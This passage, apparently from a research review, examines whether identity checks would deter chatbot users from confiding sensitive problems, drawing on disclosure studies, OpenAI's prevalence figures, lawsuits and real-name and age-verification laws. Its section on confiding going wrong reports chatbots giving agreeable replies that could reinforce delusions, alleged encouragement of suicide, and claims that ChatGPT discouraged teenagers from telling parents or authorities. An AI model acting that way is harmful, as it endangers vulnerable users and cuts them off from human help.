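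People told the most to the two chatbots they rated riskiest, the direct one and the one that helped first. Many lied instead of refusing to answer. Zhan and colleagues confirmed false answers from 40 people, of whom 33 had talked to one of those two chatbots, four to the reciprocal chatbot and three to the ordinary one. Some lied about facts, such as their age, that the recruitment platform Prolific already held and could share with the researchers. Lying about these facts did not protect them from the researchers, which suggests that people react to how a conversation feels and forget what others already know about them. This supports the view that users might forget an ID check.

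Everyone in the study entered their Prolific ID just before chatting, and more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three prying chatbots still disclosed personal information. But a Prolific ID is a pseudonym, and the study had no comparison group that chatted without entering one. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would admit to a crime or a relapse after giving their legal name.

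Zhan and colleagues also tested a form that appeared before the chat and offered a more personalised conversation in return for personal details. Only 24% of people who saw it gave any details, and 6% answered everything. More than 80% of people who talked to a prying chatbot answered all of its requests. An ID check is more like the form than the chat, because it comes first, makes an explicit request and gives people time to think. Many of the disclosures lost to an ID check may therefore be lost because people refuse it, rather than because those who pass it say less. However, the form was optional and the reward for completing it was small, so more people would probably complete a check that was required to use the service.

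Users also say they are especially reluctant to share official identifiers. *From Awareness to Practice*, a 2026 survey of 267 American chatbot users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found that they were very cautious about sharing social security, credit card and phone numbers, and more willing to share preferences and facts about relationships. The researchers recruited partly through social media and friends, and they measured attitudes, not behaviour. Still, a passport number is much more like a social security number than a preference, so users would probably be cautious about sharing it too.

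### Notices, promises and editing tools

If fear of being traced makes people hold back, giving them control over what a service keeps should make them more open. *Disclose with Care* tests this. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. Two groups knew from the start that they could edit the transcript afterwards. One of these groups also had software that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements. The third group could not edit.

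The suggestions cut identifying details by 41%. People who edited without help increased them by 3%, partly because some added to their answers while editing. But having control did not make people noticeably more open. The three groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they felt sharing information (p = 0.26) or in their willingness to discuss sensitive topics in future (p = 0.20). The quality of their answers was also similar, between 4.9 and 5.2 on a scale of 0 to 8, and the typical message was 14 words long in every group.

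The low stakes may explain these null results. All the participants who could edit also agreed to give the researchers the unedited version, so they cannot have been very afraid of what it contained. The nurse's topic would be a harder test.

Warnings during a conversation can make people more careful. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks on an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students paid little attention to privacy. In the second, a panel interrupted messages that contained details such as names or addresses and let the students remove, falsify or generalise them, and the students began protecting information. The study was tiny, the session with the panel always came second, and the students were handling data the researchers had supplied rather than their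 own personal information.

In both studies, people could protect themselves by removing identifying details and leaving the rest. The nurse can do the same today by leaving out her hospital and town, and still find out whether her old dose is safe. Once the company has her legal name, omitting those details no longer hides her identity from it, so she can protect herself only by leaving out the relapse. An ID check could therefore lead her to withhold the relapse, which would make the assistant's advice worse.

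Studies of privacy promises to chatbot users are too small to support firm conclusions. For *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gautam (2025) played a summary of a privacy policy to half of 26 participants before a voice chatbot asked them personal questions. The summary had no significant effect on how willing they were to answer or how well they understood their privacy. Gautam had calculated that the study needed 204 people, so with 26 it could have detected only a very large effect.

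Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, promised all 41 people they analysed that they would anonymise the answers and not share them with outside AI companies. Some of the most knowledgeable users were also the least guarded. They may have trusted the promise because they understood it, but the study had no comparison group without the promise, and its questions were about pets, graduations and morning routines. The larger survey experiments, in which promises helped only slightly, remain the better guide to their effect.

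### Which uses of their conversations people accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a study in which 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short invented stories about someone sharing users' conversations. The stories varied the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether users had consented, whether anyone had anonymised the conversations and whether identifying details remained. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

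| Change in the story | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 |

Anonymisation barely changed people's judgments. Its effect on appropriateness has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.5 points, and its effect on concern was not quite significant. (The paper reports p < 0.001 for appropriateness, but its test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.02.) The recipient, purpose, type of conversation and country had no detectable effect. For example, people did not rate an insurer as less acceptable than a hospital, or fighting terrorism as a more acceptable purpose than advertising.

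These null results probably understate how much people care. They contrast with the interviews about HIV testing, in which many people said that having their names reported to the government would deter them. A person who reads 30 stories that differ in seven details may also start to skim, which would shrink every effect. But skimming cannot easily explain the low ratings. Even when a hospital received conversations with consent and with identifying details removed, the estimated rating was only 41 out of 100. People seem to dislike having their conversations shared at all, and anonymisation does little to change that.

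However, disapproval of sharing is a poor predictor of what people will type. On average, these users doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% used ChatGPT for health advice, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. All of the stories also concerned what happens to a conversation afterwards, not what people choose to say in it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to an ID or age check before a conversation with a language model and measured what they then said. A provider could run this experiment, preferably with outside researchers analysing the results. It would need at least three groups.

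| Group | Before the conversation | What the service holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Logs in with an email address | Email address |
| Attribute proof | Proves to an outside company that they are over 18 | The same, plus a pass |
| Identification | Provides a document and a selfie | The same, plus a legal name |

Half of each group should read a plain explanation of when the company passes users' details to the police. The groups would differ in i, the chance that a user is identified, while readers and non-readers within each group would differ in r, the chance that someone acts on what the user says. If identification reduces disclosure only among people who have read the explanation, fear of being reported to the police is the likely cause. If the attribute proof reduces disclosure as much as full identification, users probably don't believe that the service receives only a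 pass result.

The main outcome should be the share of all people assigned to each group, including those who refuse the identity check, who make a sensitive disclosure within three months. Reviewers who don't know which group a conversation came from would judge whether it contains such a disclosure. Three months is long enough to see whether any drop in disclosure fades after the first few weeks. Researchers could use a follow-up survey to ask whether people took their questions to another service.

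The sample depends on how common disclosures are and how many the check prevents. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

where a is the share who disclose with an ordinary account and b is the share who disclose after a check.

| True share of disclosures lost (d) | People per group if 4% would disclose | People per group if 40% would disclose |
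|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35,900 | 2,310 |
| 25% | 5,300 | 350 |
| 50% | 1,140 | 80 |

A d of 10% to 25% seems plausible for a broad range of sensitive topics. Among British troops, giving a name under a promise of confidentiality reduced reports of common mental disorders by an estimated 21%, and the effect on chatbot users should be smaller because they are already pseudonymous. Detecting a 25% loss among ordinary users would take about 16,000 people across the three groups. To compare the halves that read about the police on their own, the researchers would need 5,300 people in each half, which would double the total.

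University researchers could use far fewer participants by recruiting people who have something to disclose. They might invite people who reported a relapse or serious debts in an earlier anonymous survey to try an assistant that helps with such problems. If 40% mentioned the problem without an identity check, just over 1,000 people across the three groups would be enough to detect a 25% relative drop in disclosure. Because the researchers would already know about the problem, they could also tell whether the check had deterred true disclosures or made-up ones. But the invitation would have to seem unrelated to the survey, or participants would suspect that the researchers already knew about their problems.

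People who volunteer for a study that openly requires a passport have already accepted the identity check, so researchers would have to assign participants to groups before mentioning the requirement. Zhan and colleagues handled a similar problem by concealing their full purpose until the end and then letting people withdraw their data. Withdrawal offers less protection when someone has confessed to a crime under a verified name. Researchers could arrange extra legal protection for the records, but telling participants about it would reduce the fear the experiment is meant to measure.

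A provider that has already decided to introduce a check could avoid some of these problems by randomising the date on which each user first sees it. No user would face a check only because of the experiment, and users who had not yet seen the check would serve as the comparison group.

The experiment could not realistically be made large enough to measure lost warnings of violence. If one user in 100,000 typed a serious threat, detecting a 25% fall in that rate would take about 22 million people in each group. Evidence on lost warnings has to come from the records of whole services.

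## Conversation records: what people confide and whether it helps them

Providers can count how often people tell an assistant something serious, but they rarely publish these counts. The main exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so even a tiny percentage of them is a lot of people.

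| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

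Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows together would count them twice.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, consulted clinicians about them, and used a detection system to find conversations that matched. It accepted some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Because such conversations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the total. For example, if 0.10% of users discussed suicidal plans, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of other users, it would flag 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them by mistake.

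The 0.15% could also be too low, because it leaves out people who only hint at what they mean. It covers a single week, and the share of users who show these signs at some point in a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people every week.

OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that they might change materially. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new shares. Applying the old shares to later user counts is therefore guesswork, especially because OpenAI has since changed its models.

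### What independent records contain

Outside researchers cannot see a provider's traffic, so they study conversations that users donate or make public. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages the participants had written as containing personal information.

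Most of this information was fairly ordinary. Jobs and education made up 25% of the flagged messages, and lifestyle and habits 19%. Physical health accounted for about 1.3% of all messages, sex and dating for 0.6%, mental health for 0.5% and criminal records for 0.13%, which is still about 1,600 messages.

The 34.5% is best treated as a rough figure. Zaman and Garimella describe the model's task as finding direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but only about 11% of the flagged messages fall into the matching categories, so the model seems to have applied the label much more broadly. The category shares also add up to 100%, so each message apparently counts in only one category. The nurse's question could appear under her job or her health, and the totals would not show that it concerned opioids.

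People kept disclosing for as long as they used ChatGPT. On average, 52% of a person's flagged messages came in the first half of their history, so an ID check introduced halfway through would still precede nearly half of their disclosures.

Zaman and Garimella also removed the messages in which people described themselves and asked a language model to guess each writer's country, gender and age from the rest. Among 1,057 users, it named the right country for 95% of Indians but only 53% of Pakistanis. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and half of the women, but placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A history without a name can still reveal a good deal about its writer, but the errors on age suggest that a provider could not rely on conversations alone to estimate its users' ages.

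In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that people had shared through public links. They found private details in 8.1% of the conversations. Locations and names were the most common, while only 327 of the 9,623 details concerned health, or about one for every 300 conversations. Private details appeared in 7% of ChatGPT conversations and 37% of Copilot conversations. This difference probably depends more on who shares conversations, and why, than on how candid each product's users are.

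Mollaeefar and colleagues consider 8.1% a lower bound, because people are less likely to publish their most private conversations. This is a good argument about confessions of drug use or crime, but it is less convincing for the overall rate, because their software was only 77.5% accurate when checked against expert judgments, and false alarms can easily inflate the count of something uncommon.

In the longest conversations, 60% of the private details came in the final quarter. People may relax as a conversation goes on, or may need to explain more. Either way, they could have stopped thinking about a check they passed at log-in by then, which gives a little support to the view that users would forget about it.

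People confide much more serious problems to companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

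These percentages describe only the most revealing conversations, so they are a poor guide to how often an average user mentions suicide. Some of the content may be fiction. About 31% of all donated sessions included dark or illicit role-play and 68% included romantic role-play, and software cannot always distinguish a character's despair from the user's. The substance use label is broad, since one example under it concerns a parent's addiction.

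Who donated matters as well. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version of the paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, shows that donors disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being than people who kept their chats to themselves. That would push the rates up. But donors could remove sensitive passages before uploading, which would push them down. (The supplement's text describes donors as heavier users, while its own regression shows the opposite, so it is unclear which way that difference runs.)

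Most of the gap between these studies comes from what they counted.

| Source | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Messages with any personal information | 34.5% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Messages about the writer's mental health | 0.5% |
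| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Public conversations with private details | 8.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | High-disclosure companion chats with suicidal thoughts | 18.0% |

The figures of 0.5% of messages for mental health and 0.05% for suicide are more consistent than they look, because mental health is a much broader topic and should come up far more often. The disclosures an ID check is most likely to deter seem to make up well under 1% of messages to a general assistant. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still a very large number of conversations.

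### What confiding does for people

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations relative to comparison groups, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.62. The average chatbot user would end up less depressed than about 66% of people in the comparison groups. Eight studies with 1,161 participants found practically no effect on anxiety.

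Other reviewers are more optimistic about anxiety. *The Digital Mirror* says early therapy chatbots apparently reduced both depression and anxiety in the short term. The pooled anxiety figure deserves more weight because the eight studies behind it agreed closely. Results varied a lot across the depression studies, so some programs probably help much more than others.

People in such trials usually give the researchers their contact details, so the benefit doesn't seem to require anonymity. But they volunteered to discuss depression with researchers who had promised to protect their data. The results leave out people who would never join a study under their own name, who are also the people most likely to stop confiding if they have to pass an ID check.

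A general assistant offers no course of treatment, and the evidence on ordinary confiding is more mixed. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which upset young adults felt less negative after venting to a chatbot, but their stress and their sense of support from other people did not improve significantly. Venting seems to bring relief without changing much about the situation that upset the person.

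Loneliness shows a similar pattern. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly in person beforehand. Even so, talking to a chatbot seems fairly good for someone who would otherwise be alone, but less helpful than talking to a friend.

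*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations with an AI and with a human partner, and found an advantage for the AI only among people who had chosen it. The nurse has also chosen the AI, so if an ID check sent her to a human adviser instead, she might not get the same comfort, even if the adviser were just as competent. The study also found that talking to an AI changed people's preferences about whom to turn to, even when they had not chosen the AI, so habit may explain some of the demand for these conversations.

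The benefit of confiding in a chatbot depends most on what a person would otherwise do. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, one of whom described hers as "someone I can talk to if I don't have anyone else". Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots. People with nobody else to tell, like many of the soldiers who hid suicidal thoughts from the Army, may tell no one if they don't tell a chatbot.

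One of Chiu and Foote's participants shared secrets about relationships and sex but kept the deepest ones private, and many participants worried about what the company might do with their data. These people were wary even without having verified their identity, so existing records probably understate how much they would say if they felt completely safe.

Supporters of chatbots also hope that these systems will lead people to human help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in danger to crisis lines. In the company's October 2025 tests, the new model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The tests measured the model's replies but not whether anyone called a crisis line, and very few people could reach a counsellor even if a chatbot gave out a hotline number in every such conversation.

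The nurse asks mainly because she needs a fact, and trials that measure mood don't test whether she gets it. A correct answer about her lost tolerance could save her life in the first five minutes, even if she feels no better afterwards and chatbots turn out to be useless for depression.

### When confiding goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues found that among the 12% of surveyed Character.AI users who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, those who disclosed more reported lower well-being, with a coefficient of about −0.30. Among the other users, those who disclosed more reported very slightly higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.08. Companionship users also reported lower well-being overall than other users.

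The reversal was statistically significant when the researchers grouped people by their stated purpose, but it shrank and was no longer significant when they grouped people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. About half of all users described the chatbot as a friend, partner or something similar, so the heavy disclosers who are doing badly may be a fairly small group who turn to it mainly for company.

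None of this shows that confiding made anyone unhappy. The survey measured disclosure and well-being at the same time, and unhappy people have more to confide, an explanation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They found that companion use did not make up for a lack of friends, since the link between having few close ties and low well-being was about as strong among companionship users as among others. That counts against the most hopeful claims about chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots do harm.

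OpenAI's tests are more direct evidence that a chatbot can respond badly. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 met the company's standards only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so failures would have been far rarer in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which leaves room for dispute about what a good reply is.

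But an improvement that large also means that, until October 2025, ChatGPT often gave bad replies to people who were hard to help. Someone who wrote that aircraft were stealing her thoughts needed a calm, sceptical answer, and an agreeable one could have strengthened the belief. The value of confiding depends on which model replies, so evidence from 2025 may be a poor guide to newer models.

Families have taken such cases to court. Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits followed the Raine suit in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. They allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no previous mental health problems. If the courts confirm that there were no previous problems, it will be hard to argue that an existing illness explains these cases. In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI said that Adam had shown risk factors for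 suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its rules against using it for self-harm, according to PolitiFact.

A California court has since combined many of these suits into one proceeding, and lawyers filed four more private cases on 14 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions, and that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

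State governments have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called this the first state case over harm from a chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Their examples include encouraging paranoia and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

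Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If that is true, a conversation with a chatbot can keep a teenager from having a better one with somebody else. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity.

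The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. These complaints conflict, because a company would have to learn more about its users to identify the children among them.

Lawsuits cannot show how often confiding does harm, or whether it does more harm than good. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year whatever software they used, and many of those who died would have left troubling conversations behind. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because they have no reason to sue. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the number of cases because they can show what the model told a particular person and when. A court can use them to judge whether the model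 behaved badly, but it must still decide what the person would have done without the model.

By the same arithmetic, even small effects would matter a great deal. If chatbots raised or lowered their users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. That change would be too small to see in national statistics, and none of the trials is nearly large enough to detect it.

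### Which lost conversations would matter

The nurse would almost certainly be worse off if she didn't ask her question. She needs specific information quickly, the assistant can provide it, and the alternatives are either slower or not anonymous. The same is true of a woman who asks how to leave a violent partner safely, or a man who asks whether he can stop drinking suddenly without having a seizure.

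People who confide because they have nobody else would probably lose something too, though the benefit in most studies is modest and short-lived. The loss is real if a lonely user would otherwise watch television, but there may be none if they would otherwise call a sister.

Losing some conversations with an AI assistant might do the user good. A man whose chatbot keeps agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him could be better off if he stopped talking to it. A teenager could also be better off without her AI companion if she would confide in her mother instead and her mother would help. Nobody has measured how often either condition holds.

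An ID check is badly suited to separating these cases. It mainly deters people with a lot to lose, such as the nurse, while a person who is deeply attached to a companion has an unusually strong reason to show his passport. The conversations most likely to be harmful could therefore continue after the check more often than the most useful ones. Paranoid users may be an exception, since a demand for a face scan could frighten them away, but it could also confirm their fears.

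Conversation records cannot show how many people would stop confiding if they had to verify their identity, because the records contain only what people wrote. In the survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts when answering anonymously, about 30 times the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of planning in a week. Soldiers back from a war are not typical, and suicidal thoughts are much more common than plans, but the gap could still mean that many people use ChatGPT every day and never mention that they want to die.

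Some people may already distrust a service that knows their email address. An ID check would make others distrust it too, and the records would then contain fewer disclosures, which would look like an improvement. If the 0.15% fell to 0.11%, a provider could not tell from its logs whether fewer users were suicidal or fewer were saying so.

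## Online services that began to identify or watch their users

When a law or a news story suddenly changes how identifiable a whole population is, researchers can learn more than they could from a provider's logs alone. They can compare what people did before and after the change, and compare the people it affected with people it didn't. Unlike most survey respondents, these people were pursuing their own purposes and could leave whenever they liked. The drawback is that other things often changed at the same time.

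### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on them. The aim was to curb libel, false rumours and abuse after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, according to Lee (2012) in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. The law first covered 37 sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 it covered 153 sites with more than 100,000. Users proved who they were with their national registration number. Most sites still let them post under a nickname, so other readers didn't see their names, but the sites had their names and prosecutors could use them. The nurse would be in much the same position after an ID check.

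Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, studied two political forums that the law covered. One belonged to a leading portal and displayed nicknames. The other belonged to a newspaper and had displayed real names even before the law. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions in the 60 days before and after the law began, and again around the same date in 2006, when there was no such law.

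| Share of posts | 2007, before law | 2007, after law | 2006, earlier period | 2006, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing, nickname forum | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Slander, nickname forum | 31% | 28% | 29% | 33% |
| Swearing, real-name forum | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Slander, real-name forum | 19% | 18% | 22% | 18% |

(The paper prints 22.7% for slander on the nickname forum after the law, but its own counts give about 28%.)

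Swearing on the nickname forum ended up about 36% lower than the 2006 pattern would predict. Ordinary swings in political argument, rather than the law, could account for much of that difference, because the same calculation gives a 34% increase on the newspaper forum, where the law changed almost nothing. South Korea's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, Poynter (2012) reported.

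Cho and Kim also followed individual users and found that 32% of those who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% in 2006. The law therefore didn't make known offenders stop. They may have sworn less often, or newcomers may have been more polite.

In the first three weeks, posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 a day, or 16%, while the number of people posting each day fell only from 122 to 117. Both numbers had risen in 2006. Most of the early loss therefore came from fewer posts per person, though some of the people posting may have been newcomers. Posting then grew strongly over six months, probably because of the presidential election that December. But only 31% of those who had posted in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006, and the fall was clearest among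 people who had posted just once. On Daum, another large portal, the number of comments fell soon after the law took effect and seems to have kept falling, according to *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy*.

These figures probably understate the effect of a new ID check. Most large Korean sites already asked for the registration number at sign-up, so the 2007 law required nothing new of most existing users. It mainly made them more aware of how identifiable they already were. People unwilling to give a number had already stayed off those sites before Cho and Kim began counting.

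Collecting so many names also created a risk of theft. In July 2011 hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million people, about 70% of South Korea's population, from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The real-name law made the breach worse, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*. Such a theft can let strangers connect a nickname to a real name, so even users who fully trust a company have some reason to hold back.

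South Korea's Constitutional Court voted 8–0 in August 2012 to strike down the real-name law. According to Lee, the judges said the law discouraged people from voicing dissent because they feared punishment. According to the ruling, as quoted by PogoWasRight, the law would "obstruct the formation of free opinions which form the basis of democracy". The Court also saw too little evidence that abuse had fallen. It noted that the authorities could already trace offenders through their network addresses and that users were moving to foreign services. People who wanted to post abuse did so on foreign news sites exempt from the law, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*, though nobody seems to have counted how many moved.

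A later change in Korea suggests that linking a person's comments together can lead them to post less, even without revealing their name. The portal Naver made each user's comment history public. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* compared the number of comments before and after the change and found that malicious comments fell, but so did all other kinds.

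### Age checks on adult websites

In January 2023 Louisiana began to require age checks on websites with a substantial share of pornography, and more than 20 states have followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, obeyed these laws or withdrew from the states that passed them. XVideos, a Czech rival, ignored them. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to see where people went. They used searches in states without a law to predict what searches in the other states would have been without one, and treated the difference between predicted and actual searches as the law's effect.

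| Search term | Change after three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48% |
| VPN | +24% |
| Porn | +4% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be somewhere else, such as a state without an age check.

People had searched for Pornhub about three times as often as for XVideos, so the percentages for the two sites are not equivalent. For every 100 searches for the two sites before a law, about 75 were for Pornhub and 25 for XVideos. Afterwards, there were about 37 for each. Pornhub lost 38 searches and XVideos gained 12, so roughly a third of the lost searches went to XVideos. Some of the other people used a VPN or a smaller site, and some presumably gave up.

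Lang and colleagues tested these estimates by varying their methods, which produced 800 estimates for each search term. At least 98% showed searches falling for Pornhub and rising for XVideos, and 81% showed them rising for VPNs. The version published in 2026, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, has the same figures. Search data cannot separate adults from children, so part of the fall for Pornhub may come from children whom the laws were meant to keep out.

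In nearly every state, Pornhub blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages, so the results show how people react when a site closes. The exception is Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open and relied on an attribute proof, in which a system involving the state and its contractors told it only that a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub in Louisiana still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the average of 34 points across the states studied.

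The Louisiana result is discouraging for attribute proofs. Visitors may have doubted that the site would learn only their age, or they may have disliked the extra effort when they could easily switch to XVideos. The study can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters for AI services because better evidence that the proof is private would help only with the doubt.

*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) repeated part of the analysis with data up to September 2025. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week a state lost access to Pornhub, then faded over about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and stayed roughly 25% higher. Ford, who opposes the laws, takes this pattern as evidence that people found ways around them. The decline in VPN searches is consistent with that, since a person needs to find a VPN only once, but it could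 also mean that people lost interest.

The United Kingdom's age-check rules for pornography took effect in July 2025. Ford cites reports from the time in which Wired said VPN use had soared and the broadcaster LBC said more than 50 pornographic sites had no age check. Ford adds that by that autumn the UK was considering a ban on VPNs because children were using them to avoid the checks. These reports don't establish what share of British users switched to VPNs or unchecked sites, because a rise in VPN use doesn't show how many people passed the check or gave up.

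Identity checks would probably drive away a smaller share of users from AI assistants than from adult websites. A visitor to Pornhub loses almost nothing by going elsewhere, while someone who uses an assistant may have months of saved conversations and a paid subscription there. But someone with a single painful question doesn't need that history and can ask another assistant within a minute.

### Searches and reading after the surveillance revelations

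In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from companies including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance was already years old, so the reports changed only people's beliefs about who might be watching.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. The terms came from a list of words that government analysts monitored on social media, a list of embarrassing subjects and a list of popular searches. Nearly 6,000 people each rated how much trouble one of the terms might cause someone who searched for it. After Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013, searches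 for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 10% relative to the others.

In the United States, searches that might cause trouble with a friend didn't fall detectably. This fits the prediction that people become more careful mainly about what could get them punished, rather than what is merely embarrassing. In the other ten countries, however, both kinds of search fell, which the theory explains less well.

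Marthews and Tucker found no similar drop in June 2012, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the result. It also held when they accounted for the amount of news coverage. The size of the effect is less certain. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) puts the reduction at 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes the change as small but definite, and calls a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

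Some of the missing searches may have moved to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. Its traffic grew after the revelations but was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013. However, searches about explosives or drugs are also a tiny share of all searches, so DuckDuckGo could have received many of the missing ones.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied reading, which requires no account and leaves no words behind. The study covered 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which readers opened more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted a line to monthly views before the revelations and another to views afterwards:

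views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, so c measures the immediate change. In this equation, d is the change in the monthly trend, not the share of disclosures lost. Monthly views immediately dropped by 995,085, about a third of the total for May 2013.

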